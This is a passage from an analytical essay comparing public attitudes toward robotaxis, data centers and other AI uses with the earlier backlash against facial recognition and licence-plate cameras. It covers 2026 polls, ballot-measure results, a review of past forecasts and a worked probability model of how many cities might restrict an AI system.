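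The same selection problem affects the national figures. In Pew's February survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not (Bishop 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Only about 250 respondents had taken such a ride. Among all respondents, 71% said they would be uncomfortable.

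The results from Los Angeles are less encouraging for the companies. The county has had robotaxis for some time, but MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 5% of the 1,280 residents surveyed between February and May 2026 had recently used one, and that most doubted they were safe. People in cities without the service are wary too. City & State's *Poll* (2026) reported in January that only 32% of 500 New Yorkers were interested in riding. Toronto residents would accept tests only with a human driver behind the wheel, according to Wilson's *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (2026).

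Opinion in San Francisco is also softer than the 67% suggests. In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, which Mass Transit republished, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. Unlike GrowSF, the newspaper offered a middle answer. Still, only a minority disliked the cars, even after power outages the previous December had stranded hundreds of the vehicles at intersections.

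Demand for rules has persisted even as opinion has warmed. Texans support self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies (Ardary, 2026, *Poll*). San Diego's council called for more safeguards after driverless taxis elsewhere made headlines for getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*).

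Living near a technology may move opinion toward the performance people can observe, which could be better or worse than they expected. When British towns installed street cameras 20 years ago, residents expected less crime, mostly did not see it, and became a little less keen on the cameras. Anyone on the pavement can see how well a robotaxi drives, but a passer-by learns almost nothing about the accuracy of a face camera, so there is less reason to expect living near a face camera to move opinion much either way.

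### Data centers

The clearest backlash against AI so far has been over land, water and electricity. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centers in 10 states on 3 November 2026, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters defeated all 13 that favored data centers or expressed support for them, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 of the 28 that limited or opposed data centers, rejecting only an extra review for certain developments in Harwood, North Dakota. CNBC described all 41 measures as restrictions, which conflicts with Bonatesta's account.

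Of the 27 measures that passed, five were full bans and 12 were partial bans, some of which applied only to large sites. Three imposed six-month pauses, and two required a public vote on certain projects. The others set zoning rules, required financial guarantees or only recorded opposition. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. Voters had decided six similar measures earlier in the year and favored limits every time.

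Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. In a poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters worry about the sites' demand for water, electricity and land, noise from cooling systems, and pressure on the local grid. Few of these complaints concern what the AI does. If Ohioans use chatbots at the national rate, at least 20% of them both use a chatbot and favor the ban.

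These votes come closer than any of the polls to measuring salience. A person who tells Pew that AI worries them may never think about it when choosing a senator. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centers a central part of his Senate campaign, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", and won. Democrats gained state legislative seats across the country that night, so his victory doesn't prove that the issue changed votes. But a candidate in a close race thought the issue was worth airtime, and no candidate seems to have thought the same of face cameras.

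The votes also fit the conditions behind the revolt against license plate cameras, including a local power to refuse. Measures usually reach a ballot because someone has organized a fight, so the 40 results out of 41 are evidence about places where that has happened, not about the average American town. The 13 defeated measures make the result harder to dismiss, because they were proposals that favored data centers, and supporters lost despite the advantage of choosing the question.

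About 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024 (Gottfried et al.). Democrats are now more skeptical than Republicans, a reversal like the one in partisan views of government data collection after the presidency changed hands in 2021. People who don't trust the national government to regulate AI have a reason to use local ballots when they can.

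### Which AI uses resemble which cameras

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that they depend on context, as they do in polls about facial recognition. People tend to favor AI that adds to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and to be more skeptical when it replaces judgment or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance. They also judge a system partly by the institution that runs it. Yet 99 of the studies asked about AI in general, the kind of question that revealed least about police cameras, and only 10 were about self-driving vehicles.

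It is therefore better to start from a particular use than from AI as a whole.

| Use of AI | Closest use of facial recognition | What they share | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chatbot someone chooses to open** | Face unlock | The user chooses it and gets the benefit | Conversations usually leave the device, and the tool may compete for the user's job |
| **AI summaries above search results** | Face scan at an airport checkpoint | It happens unless people avoid it | Ignoring a summary costs nothing |
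| **Software that screens job applicants** | A shop's watchlist | An organization judges people who can't easily see or correct the reasons | A mistake can cost someone a job |
| **Software that predicts crime for the police** | Live facial recognition | The state imposes it, and views depend on trust in the police | There is no van or sign for passers-by to notice |
| **A robotaxi** | No close match | – | Riders choose it, other road users don't, and everyone can watch it drive |
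| **A data center** | A license plate camera on a pole | An outside company gets the benefit, and a local body can say no | The complaint is about resources, not being watched |

Chatbots are less like face unlock than they seem. Apple keeps face data on the phone, and most people who like face unlock have no reason to fear it. But Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of Americans expect increased use of AI to make their personal information less secure. Someone can find a chatbot useful every day and still believe that its spread will harm them.

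AI uses that officials impose on people are more like the police cameras, and they can provoke a much larger reaction. In the Netherlands, officials using a biased algorithm to detect child benefit fraud wrongly accused thousands of families, and the government resigned in 2021 amid the outcry. People could be outraged without having an opinion about AI in general, because everyone could see that the families were innocent.

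The possible loss of jobs to AI has no real counterpart in the history of facial recognition. Few people will ever be wrongfully arrested because of a face match, but many know someone whose work AI could do. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025, while 30% of workers in the Quinnipiac University poll were concerned about their own jobs. If that 30% rose to 79%, worry about AI would be personal for most workers, as worry about face cameras never was.

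The legal response is harder to predict. A council can cancel a camera contract but can't stop layoffs at a private company, so people worried about jobs would more likely turn to national governments, or to unions such as those lobbying for tighter restrictions on Waymo. The British ChatGPT trial suggests that some would demand retraining and job guarantees instead of bans.

### How earlier forecasts fared

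Few people who made predictions about facial recognition gave a date, and almost none gave a probability. The predictions that can be checked were more accurate about whether the technology would spread than about what the public would think of it.

| Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Deloitte, 2017:** people would use face recognition more than fingerprints by the end of 2018 | About two years after Face ID came out, fingerprint users outnumbered face users by roughly four to one in Germany and the US | Much too early |
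| **Hartzog and Selinger, from 2018:** familiar, convenient uses would ease the way to surveillance | Police and shops did expand their use. In Australia, comfort with biometrics on personal devices rose from 39% to 61%, but comfort with police and store use stayed level after 2023 | Right about the spread, unsupported on opinion |
| **ID Tech Wire's columnist, on a 2021 study:** party views of police use could flip with the presidency, with a stark divide under a Republican | Republicans remained more favorable under Joe Biden. On facial recognition in general, their lead over Democrats doubled to 12 points between 2019 and 2025 | Wrong about the flip, partly right about the divide |
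| **The pace of city bans to December 2020, extended:** about 50 cities by the end of 2023 | About 23 | More than double the real number |

The last row is an illustrative calculation, not a published forecast. Roughly 18 American cities banned police use of facial recognition in the 20 months after San Francisco acted. Another 36 months at that pace would have added about 32 more, but the burst of bans ended.

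Laurin's prediction that polls taken before a change overestimate opposition to it has a mixed record on technology. It fits San Francisco's robotaxis, where opposition fell by 22 points. British street cameras match it only in part, because worry about civil liberties fell in most areas but support for the cameras also fell.

The University of St.Gallen article, published in November 2025, suggested that people might see more risk to their own jobs as AI grew more powerful and companies used it more widely. In American polling, the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, which fits this forecast. This is only weak evidence for it, because the trial was British and the polling was American.

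According to Mass Transit, Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, expects anxiety about the cars to fade with more exposure, as it did with elevators. He may be right, but he gave no date, so his forecast would be correct whether the anxiety faded in two years or over decades. A usable forecast would include a place, a question and a deadline, such as that at least half of Los Angeles County residents will call robotaxis safe in the University of Southern California's survey by 2029.

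### One city's odds, and two hundred cities'

Backlash against facial recognition and plate cameras came through many separate local decisions, so forecasts of AI restrictions will often have to go from one place to many. Suppose that a given city has a 50% chance of a trigger, such as a scandal over an AI system its police use. If there is a trigger, there is a 40% chance that residents organize against the system. If they organize, there is a 30% chance that the local council is willing to act. The chance that the city restricts the system is

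0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6%.

These numbers are invented. The 30% has to be the chance of a willing council in a city where people have organized, not in a typical city, because liberal cities tend to have both more campaigners and more sympathetic councils. If the true figure in organized cities were 60%, the answer would double to 12%.

If 200 such cities decide independently, about 200 × 0.06 = 12 will restrict the system, and the total will usually fall between 6 and 19. The chance that none does is 0.94^200, or about one in 240,000. A prediction that "some city will restrict this" is therefore almost certain to be right, but not very informative.

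But cities do not act independently. The same companies sell to all of them, and a story about misuse reaches residents everywhere on the same day. Suppose instead that a single national trigger affects either all 200 cities or none. Half the time it doesn't happen, and no city acts. The other half, each city has a 12% chance of acting, and about 24 do. The average is still 12, but a total near 12 is now unlikely.

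| Assumption | Average number of cities | Chance that at least one acts | Chance that 20 or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each city has its own trigger** | 12 | Over 99.99% | About 2% |
| **One national trigger for all** | 12 | 50% | About 42% |
| **A 37.5% chance of a national trigger, and otherwise a 20% chance of a local one in each city** | 12 | Over 99% | About 31% |
| **One national trigger, and campaigners organize everywhere or nowhere** | 12 | 20% | 20% |

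The third row is probably the most realistic. In most years about five cities act because of a local event, and in a bad year about 24 do. A forecaster who looked only at quiet years would think that backlash was rare and steady.

The record of facial recognition and plate cameras looks much more like cities responding to shared triggers than like 200 independent decisions. City bans clustered around the 2020 protests, and plate camera cancellations surged after national news about officers stalking former partners. Cities also influence one another, which makes it even more likely that a large number will act. For example, each city that left the plate camera network made it less useful to the rest.

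Triggers for AI may be shared even more widely, because a handful of companies supply the same few models to employers, police forces and schools across the country, and one vivid failure could affect all of them at once. A single number such as "12 cities" is therefore the least useful way to forecast restrictions. It would be better to give the probability of a national trigger within a stated period and the expected number of restrictions with and without one, and to revise the probability as soon as a scandal breaks.
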